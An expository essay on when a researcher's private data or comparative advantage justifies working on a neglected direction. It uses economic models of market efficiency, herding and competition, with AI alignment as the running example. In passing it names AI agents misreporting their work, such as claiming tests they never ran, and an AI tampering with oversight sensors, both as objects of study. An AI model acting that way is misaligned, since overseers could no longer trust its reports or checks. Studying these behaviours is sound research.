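# When private information or comparative advantage justifies working on a neglected research direction

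## Why a neglected direction invites suspicion, and who may be an exception

A researcher deciding what to work on can join a busy line of research or look for a neglected direction, meaning one that few or no people pursue, for whatever reason. A neglected direction is attractive because the first person to work on it may find results that the hundredth would not. But neglect is also a reason for suspicion, because other people have probably had the idea, and if it were both promising and feasible, some of them would presumably be working on it already. How suspicious the researcher should be depends on how good the field is at finding promising work, and on whether the researcher has something others lack, such as data, access to a system, a skill, or unusual training.

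This problem arises in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when to expect to do better than established institutions, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls that before 2015 a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. An observer at the time could have inferred that there was no productive alignment work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. Interest has grown a good deal since then, which suggests the inference would have been wrong, though not conclusively, because some of the work may have become feasible only as the systems improved.

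### The banknote on the pavement

In an old joke about this kind of inference, an economist spots a $20 note on the ground, and another economist says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up. The usual amendment, which Yudkowsky repeats, is that the reply is silly on a quiet street but sensible in Grand Central Station in New York, where a note that has lain on the floor for hours is probably fake or stuck down. Real notes do turn up on the street. When Yudkowsky asked about twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 note there, five had, one of them twice. The reply makes more sense in the station because more people have walked past who could have seen the note and wanted it.

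The joke is about the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" all available information. He sorted the tests of that claim into three groups, which became the three forms of the hypothesis. In the weak form, prices already reflect whatever an investor could learn from past prices. In the semi-strong form, they also reflect all other public information, such as announced earnings. In the strong form, they reflect even private information, so a director could not profit from knowing about an unannounced merger.

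The strong form held up worst. In 1970, Fama saw no important evidence against the other two forms and only limited evidence against this one. His 1991 sequel to that review, *Efficient Capital Markets*, reported clearer evidence that corporate insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect. Private information is therefore still profitable in one of the most heavily searched markets.

Research has no prices, and the nearest equivalent is where researchers choose to spend their time. A field would be efficient in roughly the semi-strong sense if its members soon took up every direction that the published literature showed to be promising and feasible. It would be efficient in the strong sense only if they also considered unpublished data and what individuals had learned but never written down. If a field came close to the first standard but fell well short of the second, private information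 (evidence about a direction's promise that others do not have) would be valuable.

Fama points out that nobody can test market efficiency by itself, since a test also needs a model of what the right price would be. Applying the idea to research fields has the same weakness. A test would need a measure of what each direction is worth, and researchers disagree about that far more than investors disagree about the value of a dollar.

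### What the idea implies for research

In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis in Research*, a July 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, University of Toronto computational linguist Bai Li treats a solvable open problem as a market inefficiency that a researcher exploits, and thereby removes, by solving the problem and publishing the solution. His main example is BERT, a language model released in 2018 that beat earlier systems on the standard tests of the time. He says researchers rushed to apply it to every important language problem and had finished all the straightforward applications by mid-2019.

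Li's working rule is that if an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more, a researcher should suspect that something is wrong with it. An idea deserves less suspicion if the tools are only a few months old, if it needs data or resources that nobody else has, or if it combines insights that perhaps nobody has put together. He adds that the rule applies more strongly to outsiders than to experts, because someone in a specialty that only a handful of people understand will sometimes notice a real gap before anyone fills it.

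The three-year figure is a rule of thumb from one person's experience in a fast-moving field, so it deserves little weight. The exceptions, new tools and exclusive data, are more useful. A new tool is usually available to everyone, so it explains why a good idea is still open this month but doesn't give any particular researcher a reason to be the one who pursues it. Exclusive data does give such a reason, for as long as it stays exclusive. In the discussion under the post, Li guesses that for almost any paper at the main conferences in his field, someone else would have published something very similar within one or two years. If so, a researcher who hurries to use a new tool mostly changes who publishes the idea first.

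After the statistician Radford Neal objected in the same discussion that useful methods had sat unused for decades, Li agreed that the hypothesis fits incremental research better than groundbreaking ideas. Li had originally claimed that researchers have already solved most solvable problems. He narrowed this to the important ones, since many small gaps stay open because filling them would not earn a publication.

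A field's efficiency is therefore a matter of degree. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, applies this view to philanthropy and describes efficiency as a spectrum. He writes that only the most talented and dedicated people can consistently outperform a very efficient market, while fairly little talent or dedication is enough in an inefficient one. When GiveWell began, he expected charity to be near the inefficient end, but experience convinced him that it was considerably more efficient than that. In 2012, for example, GiveWell became interested in meta-research, the study and improvement of research practice, and could not identify one major foundation working on it. A closer look turned up several major funders with a specific interest in the area. Some directions seem neglected only because the observer has not found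 the people already working on them, and Karnofsky concludes that there is no substitute for the legwork of looking for them.

Karnofsky also says that if he thought the world extremely efficient, he might put a lot of weight on personal interests and experience, because those would be the areas where he was most likely to beat the market. Efficiency is normally a reason for humility, but if other people have already taken every opportunity that everyone can see, the remaining ones are those that only a few people are placed to see or use. A person's own history is a reasonable guide to which those might be. Experience seems a much better guide than interest, because someone who has spent ten years in an industry has probably seen things that outsiders have not, whereas someone who merely finds a subject fascinating may know nothing about it that others don't. Karnofsky placed the actual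 world between extreme efficiency and extreme inefficiency, and expected large gains from choosing causes strategically.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

"Efficient" can cover several different claims, and Yudkowsky separates three of them. A price is *efficient* relative to a person if that person cannot predict its average future change, so a share price can be efficient relative to an amateur but inefficient relative to an insider.

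A market is *inexploitable* if nobody can profit from its mistakes, even visible ones. Housing is an example. Optimistic buyers can push house prices in a boom town far above what the houses will later fetch. Well-informed investors can see this happening, but they have no way to bet against an individual house, so prices can stay too high. Underpricing, by contrast, disappears quickly because any investor can buy an underpriced house.

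*Adequacy* concerns whether a system gets the results people want from it at some stated rate. A health system would be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every obvious chance to save that many lives at that price had already been taken. Yudkowsky illustrates inadequacy with a toy model of academia in which a project needs both a researcher and a funder. Researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige, so a project that would do enormous good but bring neither stays undone, however hard they compete. Adding one altruistic researcher does not help, because that researcher still can't find a funder.

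He tested the idea at home on his wife's seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lightbox, had not been enough for her. He searched for any trial of much more light throughout the home, found none, and put up more than a hundred LED bulbs anyway. Her symptoms seem to have mostly gone away. This is weak evidence for the treatment, because it comes from one patient with no comparison and he chose to tell the story after it had worked. His reasoning about the missing trial is still useful. He did not take the lack of a published trial as a sign that the idea had failed, because he doubted that researchers stood to gain much from trying it. He also did not expect fame or money from the result himself.

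A neglected direction can have good results left to find even if nobody will fund, publish or promote the person who finds them. Most people have to consider both the likely results and the career prospects, but a researcher who has secure funding and cares mainly about the results can decide on those alone.

### Why full efficiency is impossible

Even a market full of capable people who all want money cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs something to gather. Grossman and Stiglitz argue this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices reflected all information, traders could learn it for free by reading the price, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody gathered information, prices would contain none and gathering some would become profitable, so neither situation can last.

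Their model shows where things settle. A risky asset has a return made up of two parts, one that a trader can observe by paying a cost c and one that nobody can observe. Traders who don't pay try to infer the first part from the price. They can do so only imperfectly, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks. The process stops when the two groups expect to do equally well, at which point

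1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the information on sale, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the observable part of the return divided by the variance of the unobservable part. The left-hand side is the share of the purchasable information that the price fails to convey. To take illustrative figures, if n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, the share is about 11 percent; doubling the cost raises it to about 22 percent. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Fama came to accept the point. In his 1991 review he calls the extreme version of efficiency "surely false" and prefers a weaker one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned.

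Although the formula does not carry over to research, where people also explore out of curiosity or because a funder pays them to, the reasoning about search still applies. Finding out whether a direction is any good may take months, while others can read the published answer with little effort, so we would expect a field to leave more directions unexamined where examining them takes more work. Exploring one of these directions may still bring no net gain, because the traders in the model who pay for information only earn back what they paid, on average. But the model assumes that all traders start out identical. If one of them could get the information for less than the others paid, that trader would make a profit.

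### Disagreeing with the field, and having better uses for one's time

A person in that position has an *edge*, meaning anything that makes a direction more promising or easier for one researcher than for the others who could have pursued it. The LessWrong writer johnswentworth applies the market idea to any easy route to money or status, and suggests that one way around it is to be the best in the world at some relevant skill. More ordinary advantages can also give a researcher an edge.

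In a hypothetical case, a forensic accountant has files from 400 closed fraud cases that she may use but cannot share. Each file records what an employee reported and what investigators later established. She is considering using them to study how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, misreport their work, for example by reporting a test they never ran. Nobody in alignment is using fraud records for this.

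Two quite different arguments could justify her going ahead. Grossman and Stiglitz observe that people trade because their tastes differ, their endowments differ or their beliefs differ, and her two arguments correspond to beliefs and endowments. (A researcher with unusual tastes might also find neglected work worth doing. Karnofsky, answering a reader who raised the point about charity, replied that a sharp divergence from everyone else's values is some reason to doubt one's own.)

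The first argument rests on private information. Suppose the files show that false reports are most precise where no second record exists, and she has reason to expect the same of AI agents. She then thinks the direction is more promising than other researchers do, and she should be able to explain to herself why she is right. If the evidence were good and she could show it to everyone, the disagreement would disappear and other researchers would probably join her.

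The second, comparative advantage, doesn't require any disagreement. Someone has an *absolute advantage* in a task if they are better at it than someone else, and a *comparative advantage* if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose that in two years the accountant could complete either three useful studies of misreporting or two on a popular alignment topic, while an experienced machine-learning researcher could complete either four or eight. The researcher has the absolute advantage in both, but gives up two studies of the popular topic for each study of misreporting, while the accountant gives up only two-thirds of one. The accountant therefore has the comparative advantage in misreporting, even if she agrees with every specialist that the direction is mediocre for most people in the field.

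The same 400 files may support both arguments, because she can read them as evidence and also build studies from them. It would be easy to mistake support for one argument as support for the other. The files save her a year of collecting data, but that isn't evidence that AI agents misreport their work the way fraudulent employees do. A striking pattern in the files also doesn't make studying misreporting the best use of her time if another project would gain more from what she knows.

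## Working out what the neglect says and what private information changes

The forensic accountant knows that nobody in alignment uses fraud records, but she doesn't know why, and only some of the possible reasons count against using them. Someone may have tried the idea and dropped it. People may have considered it and judged it poor, or thought it was good but unlikely to bring them credit. Perhaps nobody has thought of it, or the people who did had no case files to work with.

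A failed attempt usually counts most, because the people who made it learned something others can only guess at. It counts for much less if the obstacle is gone. If a group gave up because the AI agents of the day could not carry out tasks long enough to misreport, its failure has little bearing on the agents she would study. Failed attempts are also hard to find. Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, point out that publications are visible but rejections are not, and that medical and social scientists tend to file away studies with statistically insignificant findings.

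If people looked at the idea and judged it poor, how much their opinion counts depends on what they knew. Ten machine-learning researchers who have never opened a fraud file, and who each thought about the idea for a minute, don't know much about it. If people neglect the direction because they wouldn't be rewarded for working on it, their neglect hardly counts against it. Yudkowsky read little into the absence of a trial of brighter home lighting for the same reason.

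The remaining reasons, that nobody noticed or that nobody had the means, do not count against the idea. According to some career advice for newcomers to alignment, the field is so young and small that when an apparently good thing isn't happening, it's usually because nobody has got round to it. This seems more plausible for projects that need a lot of initiative than for ideas that dozens of people could test in a weekend, and it becomes less true as the field grows. A lack of means is the most encouraging explanation for the accountant, because she has the files. She can also write to the people most likely to have tried the idea, which is an easy way to find out whether an attempt failed or the idea never occurred to anyone.

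### Selection towards easy problems

Researchers may also leave a direction empty because of how they and their funders measure progress. Wentworth (2024) makes this argument about alignment in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He says that most of the field works on problems that are easy to make headway on, instead of those most likely to determine whether humanity survives.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, each with a few months to spend on a project. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to reveal what it knows. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide who is right. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. They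 can easily see that he is making progress, but it is very hard to measure whether the problem he is making progress on matters. Across a whole field, this process would move researchers from hard problems to easy ones. Wentworth notes that it would do so even if the easy problems were the right ones.

He thinks people also flinch from hard problems. Carol, another invented researcher, is working on the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start. Within seconds she turns back to something easier, and she comes up with a justification afterwards.

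If everyone flinched, nobody has really examined the direction, so its emptiness is weak evidence against it. Alice's departure is stronger evidence, because a capable person spent months on the problem and found no workable approach. But she learned that the problem is hard for someone with her training. A researcher with the same training should take that seriously, while one with quite different tools can discount it to some extent.

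Wentworth takes it as given that the field prefers easy problems, and links to other posts that argue for it. One LessWrong reviewer later objected that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful. The mechanism seems plausible wherever funders can see output sooner than importance, but nobody has measured how much of the neglect in alignment it explains.

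The process's preference for quick, tangible results probably doesn't explain the neglect of fraud records, because comparing agents' reports with old case files would produce such results within months. The accountant would have to look for another explanation.

### The calculation in odds

Suppose she cannot find out why the direction is empty. She can still estimate how much the emptiness should lower her confidence, and how far her own evidence should raise it again. Call a direction *sound* if a competent group that pursued it would get useful results. Suppose that before considering who else is working on it, she gives hers a 20 percent chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that any group able to try it would take it up with probability 15 percent if it were sound and 5 percent if it were not. (All these figures are illustrative. The last two are low because every group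 has plenty of other things to do.)

She would then find any given group idle 85 percent of the time if the direction were sound, and 95 percent of the time if it were not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of an idle group, which is how much more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is about 0.89, so each idle group slightly lowers the odds. If n groups could have tried and none did, and if she also has private evidence with likelihood ratio L, then

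odds that the direction is sound = 0.25 × (0.85 / 0.95)ⁿ × L

and dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. The table gives the results with no private evidence (L = 1) and with fairly strong private evidence (L = 5).

| Other groups able to try, all idle | Chance the direction is sound | Chance after private evidence with likelihood ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
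| 2 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 8% | 29% |
| 20 | 3% | 12% |

Two idle groups hardly change the odds, while ten cut them to about a third of what they were. The number of groups able to try therefore matters about as much as the private evidence. Fourteen or fifteen idle groups would roughly cancel a likelihood ratio of 5 and return her to 20 percent. To reach even odds, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 if ten groups are idle, but 5 is enough if only two are.

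So she should count only the groups that had the data and skills to try the idea and some chance of thinking of it. Ten groups might qualify if anyone could download fraud files like hers, but perhaps only two if such files are nearly impossible to get. Her files can therefore help her in two ways, because their scarcity lowers n and their contents may raise L.

The contents of her files may be weaker evidence than she expects. Suppose false reports in the files are most precise where no second record exists. That pattern might have a 50 percent chance of appearing if the files are a good guide to AI agents and a 40 percent chance if they are not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. With ten idle groups, it would raise her chance from 8 percent to about 9. But suppose she then finds the same pattern in transcripts where AI agents misreported their work. If she thinks that result had a 50 percent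 chance if the direction is sound and a 10 percent chance if it is not, the ratio is 5. Her evidence is private even if the transcripts are public, because nobody else knew what to look for.

The multiplication also assumes that the other ten groups did not have her evidence when they passed. If they had seen the same pattern and still passed, she would be counting in the direction's favor evidence that had not persuaded them.

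The figures of 15 and 5 percent represent how efficient the field is, and changing them can affect the result more than changing anything else in the calculation. If the idea were obvious and well rewarded, each group might have a 40 percent chance of taking it up if it were sound. Ten idle groups would then lower the chance that it is sound to about 0.3 percent, and her private evidence would raise that only to about 1 percent. If the work brought no credit, the two take-up figures might be 3 and 2 percent, and ten idle groups would lower the chance only from 20 percent to 18. The reasons for neglect therefore affect the calculation, because anything that would have kept people away from a sound direction makes their absence less informative.

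She can't decide whether to go ahead from these chances alone. Even 8 percent might be good enough if success would be valuable and a first try would take little time or money.

### When the groups do not judge independently

Multiplying by the same ratio ten times assumes that ten groups judged independently. But they may have trained under the same few supervisors or read the same discouraging blog post. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of estimates with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be remarkably low.

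In the simplest case, all the estimates are equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The average of n such estimates is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten estimates are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. A decision about whether to take up a direction is not a numerical estimate, so this is only a rough guide. But if the accountant counted her ten idle groups as 2.7, the chance that her direction is sound would fall only to about 16 percent instead of 8, and her private evidence would then raise it to 48 percent instead of 29.

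However, dependence among the groups' decisions can also count against the idea. If all ten groups stayed away because they had heard about one careful attempt that failed, she has only one piece of evidence, but it could easily be stronger than ten groups independently dismissing the idea with little thought.

### How a herd forms

Groups can also stop judging independently just by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens even when everyone is perfectly rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

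In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, which could be a research direction. It is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and adopting it means giving up one half, so adopting is worthwhile whenever the direction is more likely to be good than bad. Each person gets a private signal, good or bad, which is correct with some probability above one half, say 70 percent. Everyone can see earlier people's choices but not their signals.

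The first person has only their own signal, so they follow it. Suppose it is bad and they reject. The second person can infer from the rejection that the first signal was bad. If the second person's own signal is also bad, they reject too. If it is good, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin to decide.

Suppose both have rejected. The third person knows that the first signal was bad and that the second probably was, though it may have been a good signal followed by an unlucky toss. Two rejections are about 3.05 times as probable if the direction is bad as if it is good. A good signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which is too small to outweigh the two rejections, so the third person rejects whichever signal they receive.

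The fourth person realises that the third would have rejected in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth person in exactly the third person's position, with the same result, and so on down the line. This is an *information cascade*, a run of people copying earlier choices and ignoring their own evidence, so that later choices reveal nothing new. (If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh.)

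Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. However unreliable the signals, the chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1 percent. If p is the probability that a signal is correct, the chance of eventually landing in the right cascade is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is about 75 percent when p is 70 percent. All that imitation makes later people only 5 percentage points more likely to be right than if each had ignored everyone else. If they could see one another's signals instead of just their choices, they would eventually be almost certain to get it right.

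A thousand people may therefore have passed on a direction because of what two of them knew. If the odds were even to begin with, their rejections raise the odds that the direction is bad to only about 3 to 1. Ten people who had each received a bad signal and rejected the direction independently would raise them to about 4,800 to 1. A newcomer whose private evidence favors the direction with a likelihood ratio of 5 would be right to pursue it after the thousand rejections, when it would have a 62 percent chance of being good, but not after the ten independent ones.

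A herd can even form on one person's evidence. If the first person's signals are slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person defers immediately, and everyone after does the same. Something similar could happen in alignment if a respected laboratory decided against a direction early and others deferred to its judgment. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this literature, cites the Talmud's account that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

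A herd rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to make people act on their own evidence again. They calculate that when private signals are 75 percent reliable, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade is 81 percent. If an average of ten extra signals became public along the way, it would be 98 percent. They suggest the adoption of hybrid corn as a real example. Iowa farmers interviewed about the years from 1928 to 1941 had known about hybrid corn for an average of nine years before they planted it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues think new information about its effectiveness probably ended the delay. This fits the model, but the delay would also make sense if the farmers were just cautious.

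Researchers are better informed than the people in the model, because they publish their reasons and talk to one another. This weakens the argument when people have discussed a direction in print. The argument applies much better when nobody has written about a direction and everyone avoids it because nobody else is working on it.

### Rejections that nobody sees

The model assumes a record of who considered the direction and turned it down, which researchers rarely have. Herrera and Hörner drop this assumption. In their version, people come across an opportunity at random times, and later arrivals see only those who invested. If nobody has invested, everyone who looked may have declined, or nobody may have looked. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists have abandoned a new idea because they reasonably believed they were unlikely to be the first to think of it.

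Time helps separate the two explanations. The longer an opportunity has existed without anyone taking it, the more probable it is that someone saw it and declined, so confidence falls gradually and then jumps if somebody invests. This somewhat supports Li's habit of counting the years since the tools for an idea appeared. Even when rejections are hidden, people may herd wrongly and pass on a good opportunity forever if private signals are limited in strength. Whether this is more or less likely than when everyone can see the rejections depends on how signal strength is distributed.

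*Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, calculates the odds in a similar situation. A fixed number of people decide in random order whether to invest, with signals that are correct 70 percent of the time. Each can see how many have invested so far, but not how many have declined or have yet to decide. Someone who has a good signal and sees no investments should put the odds that the project is good at 1.48 to 1 in a group of three, 1.03 to 1 in a group of ten, and 1.001 to 1 in a group of nineteen. In a large group, the absence of investors almost exactly cancels one good signal but never outweighs it.

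The reason is that if seeing no investors were enough to put off people with good signals, nobody would ever invest, whether the project was good or bad. The lack of investors would then carry no information, and anyone with a good signal should act on it after all. (In the accompanying experiment, people in the larger groups often held back anyway.)

This differs from the odds table, in which each additional idle group makes the direction look worse, without limit. The table assumes each group judged the direction on its own evidence. The limit applies if the groups, like the accountant, were also drawing conclusions from the fact that nobody was working on it. She should use the table if she thinks ten groups looked into fraud records and independently found better things to do. If she thinks they stayed away mostly because everyone else had, she should count their absence as roughly one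 person's mild doubt, which evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would outweigh.

### How overrating one's own evidence can help everyone else

Herds stop learning because their members no longer act on what they privately know. Bernardo and Welch (2001) argued that overconfident people can fix this. In their model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in the 2021 survey, occasional "entrepreneurs" overestimate how reliable their own signals are. They follow those signals when other people would copy their predecessors, so everyone who comes later can learn from what they do.

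In the survey's example, the second person in line is very slightly overconfident, and everyone else knows it. When this person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the second person follows the signal instead of tossing a coin. The third person can then infer both signals exactly, and no longer risks joining a cascade that began with a coin toss. If signals are correct 70 percent of the time, this slight overconfidence raises the chance that the group ends up in the right cascade from about 75 percent to about 81 percent. The second person loses nothing, because the two options looked equally good.

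Overconfidence reduces a person's chance of being right by more once a cascade has begun. Suppose the first two people have rejected (with the usual coin toss) and the third has a good signal. The third person would be right about 57 percent of the time by joining the herd, but only about 43 percent by following the signal, a loss of about 13 percentage points. But if later people know that the third person followed the signal, they all benefit from that information. The fourth person's best choice depends on the fourth signal again, so learning restarts.

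Bernardo and Welch reached their conclusion mostly through numerical analysis, according to Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, who prove a related result. Their agents interpret their own signals correctly but underrate other people's, which the authors call condescension. Signals can be arbitrarily strong, but strong ones are rare, and an exponent α measures how rare: the larger it is, the fewer strong signals there are. The agents believe that the exponent for everyone else is α̃ (alpha-tilde). As long as the two exponents differ, the expected number of people who choose wrongly is finite only if

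0 < α̃ − α < 1

so the agents must be condescending, but not too much. If they overrate one another's signals, there is some chance that a wrong herd forms and lasts forever. If they underrate them too much, no herd lasts, and people keep making both choices indefinitely. With mild condescension, the group settles on the right choice fairly quickly, even where strong signals are so rare that perfectly accurate agents would make infinitely many mistakes on average. Each agent still does worse than if they had judged the others correctly, with everything else unchanged.

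In both models, the people who trust themselves too much have real evidence and only weigh it wrongly. Someone who was confident without evidence would add noise. These results also don't give the accountant a reason to inflate her likelihood ratio, since she would take the risk and other people would get most of the benefit. But a funder who cares about what the whole field learns could reasonably pay her to try something at odds she wouldn't accept for her own sake. This works only if other researchers can see what she did. If she spends six months on fraud records, finds nothing and moves on without reporting it, the direction will look as untried to the next person who has the idea as it did to her.

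## Comparing directions by comparative advantage

To decide how to spend a year, the accountant also needs to know what she would otherwise do with it and who else might do the work. The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the most valuable alternative a person gives up by making it, and it can be very different for two people considering the same work.

Suppose she and a colleague, an experienced machine-learning researcher, can each spend the year on a popular direction or on the neglected one, fraud records. The table shows how many units of useful results each person would produce in each direction, where a unit is worth the same in both. Assume for now that the neglected direction is sound.

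| | Popular direction | Neglected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 10 | 8 |
| Accountant | 3 | 6 |

The colleague is better at both directions, but together they produce 16 units a year if the colleague takes the popular direction and the accountant takes the neglected one. If a funder gave the fraud project to the colleague as the stronger researcher and the accountant took the popular direction, they would produce only 11. This is because the colleague gives up 1.25 units of popular work for each unit of fraud-record work, while the accountant gives up only half a unit.

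These figures are illustrative, and the accountant should probably discount the 6, since it is her own estimate. The first arrangement is still the best of the four possible arrangements as long as the true figure is above 3.

### When the other person's choice matters

Neither of them needs to know about the other. The colleague produces more in the popular direction and the accountant produces more in the neglected one, so together they reach 16 if each picks their own best option.

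An example in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shows when this stops being true. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. If there is room for both in outreach, both should go there, for a total of 11. If a second person in either role would add nothing, they should split up. The total is then 8 if Dave does research and 6 if Carlie does. Dave is worse at research than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie, but he gives up only 3 units by leaving outreach, while she would give up 5.

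Comparative advantage can therefore override a person's own best option when each extra worker adds less, or when two kinds of work depend on each other. But it matters only if people respond to one another's choices. If the accountant's colleague insisted on taking the fraud records, and each direction had room for only one person, she should take the popular direction and produce her 3 units, even if that isn't the ideal division of labor.

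In practice, the accountant will rarely know the colleague's row of the table, let alone the rows of everyone else in the field. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the option where you would do the most good if you ignored coordination, then adjusting that choice only as far as the evidence about other people supports. To get such evidence, she could ask someone who runs a group in the popular direction how much the next-best candidate for a role would contribute, and what that candidate would do if turned down. If that candidate would do the same work nearly as well and has no better use for the time, the accountant would add very little by joining.

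### Adding risk and crowding

Now suppose the neglected direction yields nothing if it is unsound. If p is the chance that it is sound, the accountant expects 6p units from it, against 3 from the popular direction, so she gains by choosing it only if p is above 50 percent. The colleague would need 8p to exceed 10, which is impossible since p is at most 1.

Fifty percent is a demanding bar. Of the estimates she reached earlier with fairly strong private evidence, the 29 percent with ten idle groups falls well short, and the 50 percent with two idle groups only just reaches it. (The bar would be lower if she could find out partway through the year that the direction was unsound, and switch.)

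Crowding also lowers the bar, because other people might have produced some of her 3 units in the popular direction that year without her. If they would have produced half, she would add only 1.5 units, and the bar would fall to 1.5/6, or 25 percent. If they would have produced two-thirds, it would fall to 17 percent. A 29 percent chance is enough if others would have produced a little over two-fifths of her popular work.

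It is hard to say how much duplication there is. Li's guess that someone else would have published almost any paper in his field within a year or two implies a lot, although getting a result two years earlier is worth something. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured a narrower kind of duplication in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. In about 5 percent of 67,297 projects, another team had independently deposited the same structure before either team released it. This figure excludes teams that gave up earlier or never started because they knew of a competitor, so the true overlap is larger.

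Crowding can also lower the quality of research. Using the same database, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the structures with the highest initial potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Careful researchers can therefore still contribute to a popular direction, so crowding isn't always a reason to leave.

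A crowd might even make each newcomer more productive, because it builds tools, trains reviewers and spots mistakes. 80,000 Hours gives a formula in which the value of work in an area grows with the square of the total. If that formula holds and the colleague is already in the popular direction, the accountant would add 13² − 10² = 69 by joining and only 6² = 36 by working alone, so she should join even if she were certain that her own direction was sound. If she could persuade the colleague to move with her, they would do better still, producing 14² = 196 rather than 13² = 169. Returns that rise this steeply seem unlikely in a mature field, but less so in one with few shared methods.

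### A race for a recognised prize

The two-person table leaves out competition for credit. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models which scientists will drop their ordinary work to pursue a problem that everyone knows is important.

Each scientist i has an amount hᵢ of *scientific capital*, which covers ability, equipment, money, staff and contacts. A scientist working on a problem of difficulty d has a constant chance hᵢ/d of solving it per unit of time. The first to solve it gets a prize V and the others get nothing. Starting work on the problem has a one-off cost F, for example to learn the techniques or equip a laboratory. Working on it also has an opportunity cost of x per unit of capital per unit of time, because scientists with more capital give up more ordinary work.

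If the people who join have total capital H, they will take an average of d/H units of time to solve the problem, and scientist i will be first with probability hᵢ/H. The expected payoff of joining is therefore

Uᵢ = V(hᵢ/H) − x hᵢ(d/H) − F

which is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the ordinary work given up, minus the cost of joining. A scientist who stays out gets zero.

In their example, three specialists in ancient languages could try to decode a newly discovered sequence of symbols. Alice is a renowned scholar with capital 10, Bob is in mid-career with 5, and Carol is just starting out with 4. The prize V is 20, the difficulty d is 5, the opportunity cost x is 1, and the cost of joining is 4. Since V − xd is 15, each competitor's expected payoff is 15 times their share of the competitors' total capital, minus 4. If Alice and Bob compete, she expects 6 and he expects 1. If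 Carol joined them, she would have 4/19 of the capital and expect to lose 0.84, so she stays out.

In a second stable outcome, Alice and Carol compete and Bob stays out. Carol then expects 0.29, and Bob would lose 0.05 by joining. Bergstrom and colleagues think the first outcome is more plausible because Bob would gain more than Carol from competing and lose less if he joined by mistake. They prove a general version of the first outcome, in which researchers enter in order of capital, starting with the most, until the next one would lose by joining.

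To break even, Carol needs at least 4/15 of the total capital, or about 27 percent, and she can't get that against both of the others. Working harder on the same problem with the same tools won't help much unless it raises her capital a good deal.

But the formula also shows how an advantage could change this. Bergstrom and colleagues assume that joining costs everyone the same. Suppose Carol already owns a set of related inscriptions, so that joining costs her 1 instead of 4. She would then expect to gain 2.16 even if Alice and Bob both competed, so she would enter whatever they did. Bob would lose slightly by staying in, so he would drop out. Carol, who has the least capital of the three, would have displaced a more senior researcher because she had the data. Having less valuable ordinary work would help her less. If joining still cost her 4, her opportunity cost would have to fall from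 1 to 0.2 before she could break even against Alice and Bob.

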